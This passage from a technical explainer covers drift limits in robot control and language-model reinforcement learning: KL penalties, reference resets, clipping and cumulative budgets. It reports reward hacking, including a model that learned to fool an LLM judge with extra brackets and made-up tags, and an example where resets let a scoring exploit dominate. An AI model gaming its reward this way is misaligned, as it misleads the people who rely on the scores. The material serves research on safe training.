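A designer can easily restrict absolute commands to a region, but a single command can still tell the arm to cross the whole region in one step. An arm that takes absolute commands therefore needs a per-step limit, just as an arm that takes deltas needs a boundary.

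### Do fixed targets remove the error on real arms?

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, tested this on a Franka arm, a common research robot. They trained a network to predict how far the gripper had actually moved at each step of recorded demonstrations, then sent these predictions directly to the arm as delta commands. Because arms often move less than commanded, the arm fell short and failed every attempt at four tasks, such as stacking cups.

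Their solution is an adapter, a linear formula that converts each desired displacement into a command large enough to produce it. After every step, the adapter compares the command with the resulting motion and adjusts itself. They also tried two alternatives, stiffening the arm's controller and sending absolute targets computed by adding up the predicted deltas within each plan.

| Method | Tracking error on a replayed path | Success at moving a box onto a desk |
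|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 14.6 mm | 94% |
| Stiffer controller | 29.9 mm | 20% |
| Accumulated deltas | 40.1 mm | 45% |

Accumulating the deltas probably helped. In another test on the box task, an adapter that started from the raw deltas and could only adjust during the attempt never succeeded. But fixed targets did not remove the error, because the arm did not reach them accurately either. The worked example assumes that the last error is small, and on this arm it evidently was not. The stiffer controller had a smaller tracking error than accumulated deltas but a lower success rate, so average error is only a rough guide to task success.

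Accumulated deltas have another problem, which is that errors in the network's own predictions add up. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, derive a worst-case bound for a plan of *k* commands:

$$\lVert e \rVert_2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{2k+1}{\pi}\,\lVert \varepsilon \rVert_2$$

where ε lists the errors in the predicted increments and *e* lists the resulting errors in the targets. For 60 commands, which is two seconds of motion, the factor is about 39. If the errors are independent and average zero, the typical factor is only about 5.5. For relative and absolute commands it is 1, because an error in one target does not affect the next.

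The experiments are consistent with the direction of this result. On a real arm, relative commands outscored accumulated deltas by over 10% on average, and did better in all three tasks, which were touching a cube, picking up a cup and placing a cup on a plate.

### Why absolute commands often do worse

Relative commands usually do better than absolute ones in practice, even though absolute commands should do at least as well if accumulated error were the only factor. Feng and colleagues compared the two in over 13,000 trials on real robots, plus tests in simulation, using two kinds of network and two coordinate systems (gripper positions and joint angles). Relative commands had the higher average score in all four combinations, by 8 to 15 percentage points. In the best combination, they scored 88.0 against 79.6 for absolute commands.

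They attribute the gap mainly to learning. To output an absolute position, a network must use images to work out where everything is in the robot's frame, whereas a relative command requires only the next displacement. However, absolute commands did better with both kinds of network on a two-arm task with 500 demonstrations and gripper positions as the coordinates. Absolute commands worked best when the arm carried out two seconds of each plan before replanning, compared with one second for relative commands.

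Yi and colleagues tested all three kinds of command on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. They trained networks that take camera images and a written instruction, and that plan 24 commands for a Franka arm at a time. The networks differed in whether they chose each coordinate from 512 discrete values or predicted a continuous number, and in whether they produced the plan in one pass or refined it over several. The table gives the success rates:

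| Type of output | Delta | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, refined | 51.6% | 53.9% | 47.0% |
| Continuous, refined | 50.2% | 52.7% | 39.0% |
| Discrete, one pass | 50.2% | 49.2% | 46.8% |
| Continuous, one pass | 37.3% | 38.8% | 17.4% |

Absolute commands did worst with every network. Delta and relative commands differed by at most 2.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. If errors accumulated during the 24 steps, they had little effect on success. New camera images at the start of each plan may have let the networks correct most of them.

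Suppose a joint should stay at 1.0, but an earlier error has left it at 0.7. The increment in the training data is zero, so a network that reproduces it leaves the joint at 0.7, while an absolute target of 1.0 brings it back. As this example suggests, *TTT in VLA Models* (2026) found that absolute targets gave smaller errors than increments in a test that fed predicted positions back into the network. On a real robot, however, the network with absolute targets completed less of its tasks than the one with increments.

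### Moving between robots

Increments also make it easier to combine data from different robots. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, write that absolute targets let the robot correct each error at the next step but tie the data to one robot's joints or to the position of its base. An incremental instruction, such as moving 10 mm to the left, makes sense wherever the base stands.

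This advantage applies to the motion the arm achieves, but the command that produces that motion may not transfer to another arm. Lee and colleagues recorded commands on one Franka arm and replayed them on another of the same model. The tracking error was 32.6 mm, compared with 6.3 mm on the original arm. A network trained to predict commands succeeded at the box task 98% of the time on the first arm but 18% on the second. A network that predicted achieved motion and used the adapter succeeded 84% of the time on the second arm.

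Increments also cancel constant calibration errors. If a joint sensor reads *b* degrees too high, then

$$(q_{t+1} + b) - (q_t + b) = q_{t+1} - q_t$$

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) gives the example of two identical robots whose joint sensors read 30° and 34° in the same pose. If each joint turns by 5°, the absolute targets in the data are 35° and 39°, but both increments are 5°.

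However, the position readings that the network receives still contain the offset. A network trained on increments failed all 30 trials when the team ran it on a robot with miscalibrated joints. A workspace boundary has the same weakness, because it depends on knowing where the arm is. At the end of a 700 mm arm, a 4° error at the shoulder moves the boundary by about 49 mm.

A reference point can also stay fixed for one task and then reset. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, tried this with a robot that slides along rails in front of shop shelves and stands fallen bottles upright. They changed the reference point only for the two rail coordinates:

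| Reference point for the rails | Success at familiar positions | Success with new positions and bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Position at the start of the task | 50% | 25% |
| Position at the start of each plan | 20% | 20% |
| Fixed frame of the rails | 5% | 0% |

The robot drifted during precise stages when its reference point was reset with every plan. That version also received no reading of its rail position, so the choice of reference point may not explain the whole difference. With the fixed frame, the robot made dangerous movements at unfamiliar positions, and Alvarez and colleagues stopped the test and scored it as zero. Measuring from the position at the start of the task avoided both problems, but it limits drift only within one task, so small displacements can still accumulate if each task begins where the last one ended.

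### Accidental and pursued drift

The drift in these comparisons is accidental, caused by errors in prediction or movement that leave the arm away from its intended target. The networks compared on real arms and on RoboCasa learned by copying demonstrations, with no reward that could favor a distant position. Drift can also be *pursued*, as when an agent keeps opening a hotel valve because the reward is higher at 90%. The robot studies did not measure pursued drift.

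Measuring commands from a fixed frame reduces accidental drift, but it can also let an agent drift more precisely toward a place it is rewarded for reaching. Suppose an arm earns more reward the closer it gets to a shelf 500 mm away, outside its intended area. It can send absolute targets of 10 mm, 20 mm and so on, each 10 mm past the last and so within a 10 mm cap on change per step, and stop 1 mm from the shelf. With uncorrected delta commands, it would stop 50 mm from the shelf. Better cameras and an adapter would also help it get there. More accurate movement does not change where the agent is trying to go, so the designer has to limit or penalize the arm's distance from a fixed point to prevent this.

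Unwanted movement can also come from the demonstrations. The Maniformer paper reports on a robot trained on data in which 80% of the demonstrations contained pauses and detours. Compared with clean data, the demonstrators' wrist path was 0.215 m longer on average, and the trained robot's was 0.194 m longer. The robot had learned most of the detour, so correcting its tracking errors would only have made it follow the longer path more closely.

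Accidental and pursued drift look different in a robot's records. If the arm stops 1 mm short on each of 50 deltas, the commands add up to 500 mm but the arm is at 450 mm. When an agent pursues a distant position, the commands and the measured position can agree closely while both move away from the start. An alarm for tracking error would miss pursued drift, but an alarm for distance from the starting position could catch either kind.

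The second alarm needs measured positions, because a log of delta commands is not enough to reconstruct the arm's path. *DynaMimicGen* (2025) describes this problem in a simulated robot whose controller did not fully reach each intermediate target. Recovering the path required replaying the commands in simulation and recording where the arm went.

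## Fixed and moving reference models in language-model training

Reinforcement learning tends to produce pursued drift in a language model, because every update raises the probability of text that earned a high reward. Developers restrain this drift by limiting how far each update moves the model from the policy that wrote the latest batch of training text, and by penalizing the model's KL divergence from a *reference model*, usually a copy saved before reinforcement learning began. The per-update limit has a moving reference point, because every new batch comes from a newer policy. The reference model stays fixed unless the developers replace it with a more recent copy, which is called a *reference reset*.

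In this kind of training, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response. Its source may be a program that checks the answer, another language model that judges the response, or a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The model writes a batch of responses, the scorer rates them, and the training algorithm makes one or more updates before the model writes the next batch.

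### From TRPO to clipping

TRPO set the pattern in 2015 with its cap on the KL divergence between successive policies. Enforcing that cap takes a costly calculation of how the divergence curves as the weights change. As *BandPO* (2026) recounts, PPO removed the calculation in 2017 and came in two versions, one with a KL penalty and one with clipping. The penalty in the first version measures change from the previous policy, so it is a per-update limit too and should not be confused with a penalty towards a reference model. The clipped version became the standard for language models. For each token it maximizes

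$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here μ is the policy that generated the batch, *r*ₜ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, *A*ₜ is the estimated advantage, and ε is typically 0.2. Many developers now use a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which estimates the advantage by comparing a response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt.

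Even perfect clipping would leave total drift open, because the permitted band moves with μ and a 20% rise per batch compounds.

The theory behind trust regions also covers only one update at a time, and for long texts it promises little even then. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an update improves the expected reward by at least its estimated gain minus

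$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,v^2$$

where ξ is the largest possible reward, *T* the maximum length in tokens and *v* the largest total variation at any token. With 1,000 tokens and *v* = 0.01, the deduction is about 200 times the largest reward, so the guarantee is empty. The deduction falls below the largest reward only when *v* is less than about 0.0007.

### Does clipping hold the limit it sets?

Clipping often fails to keep the probability ratio within the band, as the hopping-robot tests showed. Wang and colleagues explain that once an update has overshot the band, the token's gradient is zero, so nothing pulls the ratio back. Updates for other tokens can push it further out, because all tokens share the same weights. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) suggests adding a KL term to keep the policy within the trust region.

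Clipping also checks the wrong quantity. The total variation between the old and new policies in a given state is half the average of |*r* − 1| over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities under the old policy, but PPO checks the ratio only for the sampled token. Qi and colleagues give two examples. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, though the probability has changed by less than 0.01. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808, which is inside the clipping range, though the probability has changed by 0.19. Their alternative, DPPO, blocks an update when the change in the sampled token's probability exceeds a threshold, whatever the ratio.

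To test whether this matters, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, but methods with no trust region collapsed. Small steps alone did not prevent this, since the learning rate was only around one millionth. The gap between the software that generated the text and the software that trained the model kept growing until performance failed.

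One method in the comparison clipped its updates but still collapsed. It calculated the ratio from probabilities that the training software had recomputed, instead of the probabilities used to generate the text. When Qi and colleagues made the same switch in a stable version of DPPO, it also collapsed. They traced most of the instability to at most 0.5% of updates, in which training sharply lowered the probability of a token from a poorly rated response. Blocking only the updates that had lowered such a token's probability by 0.5 or more stabilized training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not.

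These results seem to conflict with the hopping-robot tests, in which PPO did better when it broke its limit. Two differences could explain this. The language-model runs lacked the network for estimating future reward that Wang and colleagues credit for the robot's better performance. The language-model runs also had a mismatch between two pieces of software, which the robot tests did not.

A newer method repairs the missing pull. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, multiply each token's gradient by a weight that shrinks as the token's probability moves away from its value under μ:

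$$w_t = 1 - \frac{|\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \mu(y_t \mid s_t)|}{\delta}$$

With δ = 0.1, a shift of 0.05 halves the gradient, a shift of 0.1 cancels it, and a shift of 0.15 reverses it at half strength. When an update is already moving the token back, the minus sign becomes a plus, which speeds up the correction. Yao and colleagues report more stable and efficient training than with hard limits. The pull is still towards the policy that generated the latest batch, so it enforces the per-update limit better but doesn't limit the total drift.

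### The best policy under a KL penalty

A penalty towards a fixed reference model does limit the total. For a single prompt, let *r*(*y*) be the reward for response *y*, π₀(*y*) its probability under the reference model, and *b* the strength of the penalty. Training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; b\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

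Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = *b* log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + *b* log *Z*. Substituting this for the reward in *J* makes the π₀ terms cancel and leaves

$$J(\pi) = b\log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Since KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, π\* is the unique optimum. It multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/*b*) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

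The same objective yields a bound on drift. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. A policy that scores at least as well on *J* as the reference model can have gained at most 1 in reward, so its penalty is at most 1 and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \frac{1}{b}$$

The same bound holds after any number of updates, provided that the reference stays fixed and training has not made the objective worse than it was at the start. The bound is loose when the penalty is weak, so at *b* = 0.01 it allows a divergence of 100.

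### What a reset does to the penalty

Suppose training converges to the optimum π₁, and the developers then make π₁ the new reference and train again with the same *b*. The second optimum is proportional to π₁(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*), and π₁ already contains one such factor. After *K* rounds,

$$\pi_K(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{K r(y)/b} \;=\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(b/K)}$$

Training for *K* rounds with a penalty of strength *b*, and resetting the reference model to the current model between rounds, gives the same optimum as one round with a penalty of strength *b*/*K*. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The bound on total divergence therefore rises from 1/*b* to *K*/*b*, and it grows without limit if the resets continue.

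For a worked example, let one answer have reward 1 and an original probability of 1%, let all other answers have reward 0, and set *b* = 1. Each converged round multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by *e*, about 2.72:

| Converged rounds | Equivalent single penalty | Probability of the rewarded answer | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
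| 5 | 0.2 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

With a fixed reference, the probability of the rewarded answer would stay at 2.7% however long training continued. If the reference is reset each round, the model almost always gives the rewarded answer after ten rounds, even though no round moves it more than 0.13 in KL from that round's reference.

That is good if the answer is correct. But suppose half of a model's responses to a prompt are correct and earn a reward of 1, one in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring and earns 1.5, and the rest earn 0. With *b* = 1, the exploit has a probability of 0.02% after one round, 2.9% after ten and about 81% after twenty. A developer who looked at samples after the first few rounds would probably not see it. Exploiting a flaw in the reward is called *reward hacking*, and developers adopted the KL penalty mainly to prevent it.

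Real training rarely converges between resets, so the drift per round is usually smaller than these figures. The equivalence also applies only to the end point of training, and two methods with the same theoretical end point may take different paths and stop at different places.

### Prolonged training with resets

The case for moving the reference is that a fixed one eventually stops useful learning. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Scaling Up RL*, after training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU-hours. They observed that the KL term can come to dominate the objective as the model moves away from its reference, which shrinks the updates. So they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model whenever scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving.

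The training used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and consisted of eight successive runs. Liu and colleagues report average gains over the original model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the original model consistently put its answers in the wrong kind of marker, even on easy problems.

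It is hard to tell how much the resets contributed. When the team simply extended the first run, scores on a set of competitive programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's running record of past gradients, which could have stabilized training by itself. Later runs also changed the data, the reward, the number of responses per prompt and the maximum length.

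The penalty in these runs was also very weak, at *b* = 0.0001. By the formula above, a fixed reference at that strength would let the odds of a fully rewarded answer grow by a factor of *e*^10,000, so the original reference would barely have restricted where the model could end up. GRPO rescales rewards, which changes the exponent but not this conclusion. If the resets helped, they must have done so by changing the updates during training rather than by permitting a more distant optimum.

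### Resets against weaker penalties

Ackermann and colleagues tested that distinction directly. If a reset only weakens the penalty, then lowering *b* should work just as well. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using one reward model for training and a larger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the preferences that the training was supposed to satisfy. The gold model also judged the results. The table gives the percentage of summaries that it preferred to a reference summary:

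| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reset every 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets did clearly better in three cases and made no real difference in the fourth. With the smallest Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of constant penalties, and none matched the resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to *b*/*i* in round *i*, which in every round has the same theoretical optimum as resetting. This schedule did better than a constant penalty but worse than the resets.

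The formula predicts that, after five rounds, a penalty of 0.3 with resets of the reference model should match a penalty of 0.06 with a fixed reference model. At step 1,200, the two runs did have similar scores from the reward model used in training, but the run with resets scored much higher with the gold model.

Their explanation is that training for longer between resets brings the model to a flatter optimum. Just after a reset, the gradients spike and the reward climbs quickly. If training continues after the reward has levelled off, the gradients shrink and the model settles in a region where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. In their measurements, the training reward model was also more accurate on text from those regions. The next round then starts where the reward is more trustworthy, and the new reference keeps the model near that point, which a weaker penalty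 towards the original model does not do.

The mathematical argument for this assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, neither of which describes text very well. A test with DPO, which learns from pairs of responses without a reward model, fits the explanation better. Resets changed DPO's win rate by no more than two points in either direction, as expected if they help by making a reward model more accurate.

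The advantage did not carry over to a second task, following general instructions, with another language model as judge. Resets scored 17.4% against 16.9% for a fixed reference with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, 27.1% against 27.6% with 1.5 billion, and 49.2% against 52.8% with 3 billion. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5-billion case with two more reward models. Resets scored higher than the fixed reference with the most accurate reward model, 42.4% to 38.5%, and lower with the other, 22.3% to 25.1%. Three runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because moving the reference is riskier when the reward guiding it is poor.

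At all three model sizes on that task, a direct penalty on the size of the gradient did better than either kind of reference, at 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. This method uses no reference model. It is meant to keep the model where the reward is accurate, without limiting how far the model moves.

### The case for dropping the penalty

Some developers have removed the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the large models trained without one, and Kimi K2 among those that kept it. The penalty slows training and may not improve the result. A model that has to learn long chains of reasoning must also move far from where it began, so penalizing that movement works against the purpose of training. When a program checks the answers, the model also has less to exploit than it would with a learned reward model.

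Liu and colleagues reply that the argument about long reasoning applies mostly to models fresh from pretraining. Their model could already reason coherently, and they found that a small KL penalty kept its outputs varied and its training stable. Their own tests weaken this defence somewhat, because raising PPO's upper clipping threshold also helped keep the outputs varied without a KL penalty.

The type of reward seems to matter most. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, with either a program or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judging the answers. The table gives true accuracy on test problems:

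| Judge | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With a program as judge, the penalty was useless or harmful, though the team had not tuned its strength for this task and a weaker penalty might have done less harm. With a language model as judge, the larger model trained without a penalty ended up far worse than before training. When the smaller model was trained without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early. The model had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and made-up tags.

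Verma (2026) also reports this pattern in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on training runs with one or a few GPUs, and calls it "reference drift". The reward rises steadily, divergence from the reference model climbs without levelling off, and scores on a held-out test fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma blames a penalty that is too weak and recommends a strength of at least 0.001, ten times what Liu and colleagues used. Verma bases this diagnosis on experience rather than a controlled comparison.

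Verma considers it reasonable to replace the reference model about every 100 steps if the algorithm is designed around a moving reference. But if the reference is there to preserve the original model's abilities, replacing it weakens that protection, and Verma advises keeping the original, strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier.

Resetting the reference model also interferes with this kind of monitoring. The measured divergence drops to zero at each reset, although the model being trained has not changed. A team that tracks only the divergence from the current reference would see a series of small increases, each of which looks harmless. To measure the total drift, the team has to keep the original model and measure divergence from it too, even if the penalty no longer uses it.

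### Divergence from the base model and forgetting

A large divergence from the original model matters only if the model loses something valuable, such as its other abilities, which training on a new task often damages. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts this forgetting and settled on the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task.

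Much of the evidence comes from a small network that first learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and was then trained only to tell odd digits from even ones. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the method used in this second stage and recorded how much the network forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence from the original network explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Total variation distance explained 80%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In language models with 3 billion parameters, which learned mathematics, science questions or tool use, KL divergence explained 71%.

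Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty, forgot much less than *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate given answers. The formula for the optimum suggests why. With rewards of 0 and 1, as *b* shrinks towards zero, the best policy gives all its probability to correct answers but keeps their original proportions. If a correct answer began at 1%, the divergence cannot exceed log 100, about 4.6. They prove that, under idealized conditions, training without a penalty converges to this policy, which is the closest to the starting model among all policies that always answer correctly. The policy that supervised fine-tuning reaches depends on the supplied answers and can be far from the starting model.

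This supports dropping the penalty when the reward is reliable, but closeness is measured from the start of that particular training run. If developers train on one task after another, each run may stay near its own starting model while the models move steadily away from the first one. The theorem also doesn't help when the reward is wrong, because the closest policy that fully satisfies a flawed reward may still be a bad one.

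*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and the loss of other abilities across its models, methods and datasets. Some models with a larger divergence forgot less. Its estimates of divergence came from 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weaker correlation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the 96% figure from the digit experiment as evidence that developers can estimate forgetting from divergence, but divergence predicted forgetting less precisely in the language-model results.

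Training can also change how a model behaves towards its users. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, then tested 15 other traits, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Supervised fine-tuning shifted scores up or down by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. The reinforcement learning included a KL penalty, so the result does not show how far scores would shift without one.

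One experiment tested the effect of a fixed reference by adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning of two of the models. As the penalty's strength rose from 0 to 0.5, the average shift fell from 4.68 to 2.29 points, and the number of measures that had clearly moved fell from 32 to 13 out of 112. At a strength of 0.05, the penalty had almost no effect, and 33 measures had clearly moved.

The stronger penalty reversed improvements as well as damage, because it pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour whether or not that behaviour was good. Testing behaviour alone can also understate how far a model has moved from the original. During supervised fine-tuning without a penalty, some traits worsened early and then partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept moving further from the original's.

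## Budgets on total change

Penalizing a model's distance from a fixed reference makes drift costly, but a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. For a firmer limit, a designer can cap the total change and stop the agent when it reaches the cap. Three limits of this kind are easy to confuse. With *x*ₜ for the agent's position and *L*_T for its path length after *T* steps, they are

$$\lVert x_T - x_0\rVert \le C \;\text{(displacement cap)}, \qquad L_T \le B \;\text{(path budget)}, \qquad \frac{L_T}{T} \le a \;\text{(average cap)}$$

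A *displacement cap* limits how far the agent can be from its starting point. A *path budget* limits the total length of all its steps, including those it later undoes. It is one kind of *cumulative budget*, which limits summed change and is partly used up by each step. An *average cap* limits the average length of the agent's steps.

Suppose an agent starts at 0 on a line and at each step either moves one unit or stays put. The table compares a displacement cap of 5, a path budget of 20, and an average cap of 0.2 units per step, which also allows 20 units over the first 100 steps.

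| Limit | Agent walks straight out | Agent paces between 0 and 5 | Agent must return home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement cap of 5 | Stops at 5 | Never stops | Can go out to 5 and can always return |
| Path budget of 20 | Stops at 20 | Stops after two round trips | Can go out to 10 at most |
| Average cap of 0.2 | Reaches 20 after 100 steps and 200 after 1,000 | Never stops | Can go any distance and return, given time |

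The displacement cap is the most direct limit on cumulative drift. The path budget also limits drift to 20, because displacement never exceeds path length. The path budget is the better choice when movement itself does damage, as with valve wear, but it can leave the agent unable to return to its starting point. An agent that moves back and forth between 0 and 4 uses its last unit to reach 4 and has to stay there. To avoid this, it has to check before each outward step that the budget left after the step would be enough to return to 0.

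The average cap sets no fixed limit on drift. Multiplying both sides by *T* gives *L*_T ≤ *aT*, and this limit grows for as long as the agent runs. The cap also lets the agent save up unused allowance, so after resting for 1,000 steps, it could move for 250 steps in a row.

Limits on averages are common in research on *constrained Markov decision processes*, in which an agent maximizes reward while keeping certain quantities within bounds. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives an algorithm whose total violation of such a limit over *T* steps grows no faster than about √*T*, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The average violation per step therefore shrinks towards zero, though the total may keep growing. Over a million steps, for example, √*T* is 1,000, or 0.001 per step.

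A discounted budget can also leave total change unlimited. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that moves one unit per step forever has a discounted path length of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so it never exceeds a discounted budget of 20.

### Charges and refunds

A budget limits total change only if the amounts counted against it add up to at least that change. For policy updates, total variation meets this condition, but KL divergence does not. For a Gaussian policy with fixed variance, a designer can count the square root of each update's KL divergence instead. A hundred updates with a divergence of 0.01 then count as 0.1 each, or 10 in total, and squaring that total gives the correct maximum of 100 for the KL divergence between the first and last policies.

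As with the distance alarm for robot arms, the charge should also reflect measured change rather than commands.

A budget that refunds steps back toward the starting point limits displacement rather than path length. If an outward step uses one unit and a step back returns one, the amount used equals the agent's current distance from its starting point. This suits the agent that releases rainwater to hold a tank's level steady, because that routine work then uses up none of the budget. Refunds are less appropriate when the harm outlasts the change, as when flowers die while a tank is empty and refilling it doesn't revive them.

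Yu and colleagues build refunds into the reward. They keep a running total *z* of how far the agent has overspent and change the reward for each step to

$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z')$$

where *z*′ is the total after the step. The function Φ is zero for totals below zero, curves upward until *z* reaches a chosen width, and then rises in a straight line. With a width of 10 and a final slope of 1, the first unit of overspending costs 0.05, the tenth costs 0.95 and every later unit costs 1. Undoing a unit returns exactly what it cost, so the sum of all charges and refunds depends only on the final total.

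An agent that is below its limit gets no bonus for using even less, but its unused allowance carries over. If it is 30 units under the limit, it can later use 30 extra units before it incurs a penalty. This is reasonable for an average limit on power use, but not for a limit on drift, because 30 days of little change do not make a large change on the next day any safer.

### Spreading the allowance

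The simplest schedule divides the budget evenly. A budget of 20 over 100 steps allows 0.2 per step, but the designer must know the number of steps in advance, and nothing is left for step 101. The designer can instead let the agent use the budget at any rate, but the agent may then use all of it in the first 20 steps and be unable to respond to later events.

A shrinking series, like the 10/*k*² schedule for the valve, needs no end date but leaves very little for later steps. Suppose step *k* may use *B*/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. With *B* = 20, the allowances are 10, 3.3, 1.7, 1 and so on. Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the total after *n* steps is

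$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{B}{k(k+1)} = B\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which never reaches *B*.

Differential privacy, the field that supplied the *n*² bound on KL drift, has long dealt with the same choices. An organisation that publishes statistics adds random noise, so that including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. When it publishes a second statistic, the factors multiply and the exponents add:

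$$e^{\varepsilon_1} \times e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}$$

The organisation can therefore set a total ε, called a privacy budget, and deduct from it for every answer. A total of 1 allows ten answers at 0.1 each or a hundred at 0.01. For a simple count of people, the standard method adds an average error of 1 divided by the amount deducted, which is 10 people in the first case and 100 in the second. Splitting the same budget among more answers therefore makes each one less accurate. The organisation can't restore a deduction, because nobody can take back a published answer, and once the budget is used up it has to stop answering questions about those records.

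The total can also vary during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) presents two algorithms that automatically adjust an agent's starting budget to reduce violations while it is still learning. One is based on a standard industrial feedback controller and the other on reinforcement learning.

### Why the agent must see what remains

An agent at position 5 with 15 units left can keep exploring, but one at position 5 with 5 units left must go home immediately. A policy that takes only the position as input has to treat these cases alike.

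The solution is to make the remaining budget part of the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) does this for an agent that is allowed only a fixed number of units of damage. A counter starts at the full budget and drops by one with each unit of damage. The agent can then act on its position and the counter alone, without remembering when or how the damage happened.

*Sauté RL* (2022) uses the same idea for costs of any size. With *z*ₜ for the remaining budget, *l*ₜ for the cost of the current step and γ for the discount factor on costs, its definition gives the update

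$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma}$$

When γ is 1, this is plain subtraction. When γ is 0.95, an agent that starts with 20 units and uses one per step has (20 − 1)/0.95 = 20 left after every step. A designer who wants a lasting limit on drift should therefore leave the costs undiscounted. Because the budget is the starting value of *z*, a policy trained this way can work with different budgets.

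The drawback is a larger state space. Yu and colleagues round their running total to a grid with about 4*T*^1.5 levels, or about four million levels for each original state over 10,000 steps. But the agent doesn't have to learn how the total changes, since that is simple arithmetic.

### When the budget runs out

In *Sauté RL*, the reward becomes infinitely negative once the agent exceeds its budget, so training favours policies that never do. The method of Yu and colleagues lets the agent continue past the budget, with a penalty of at most a fixed amount per unit of excess. The bounded penalty is easier to analyse, but it only discourages the agent from exceeding the budget and doesn't rule it out.

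After a hard stop, the agent needs something safe to do. If a hotel valve uses up its budget while 90% open on a hot afternoon, freezing it there leaves the cooling on all night. A car can't stop steering halfway round a bend. The designer can reserve part of the budget for returning to a safe position, or hand control to another system, as the hotel controller does when it falls back to shadow mode.

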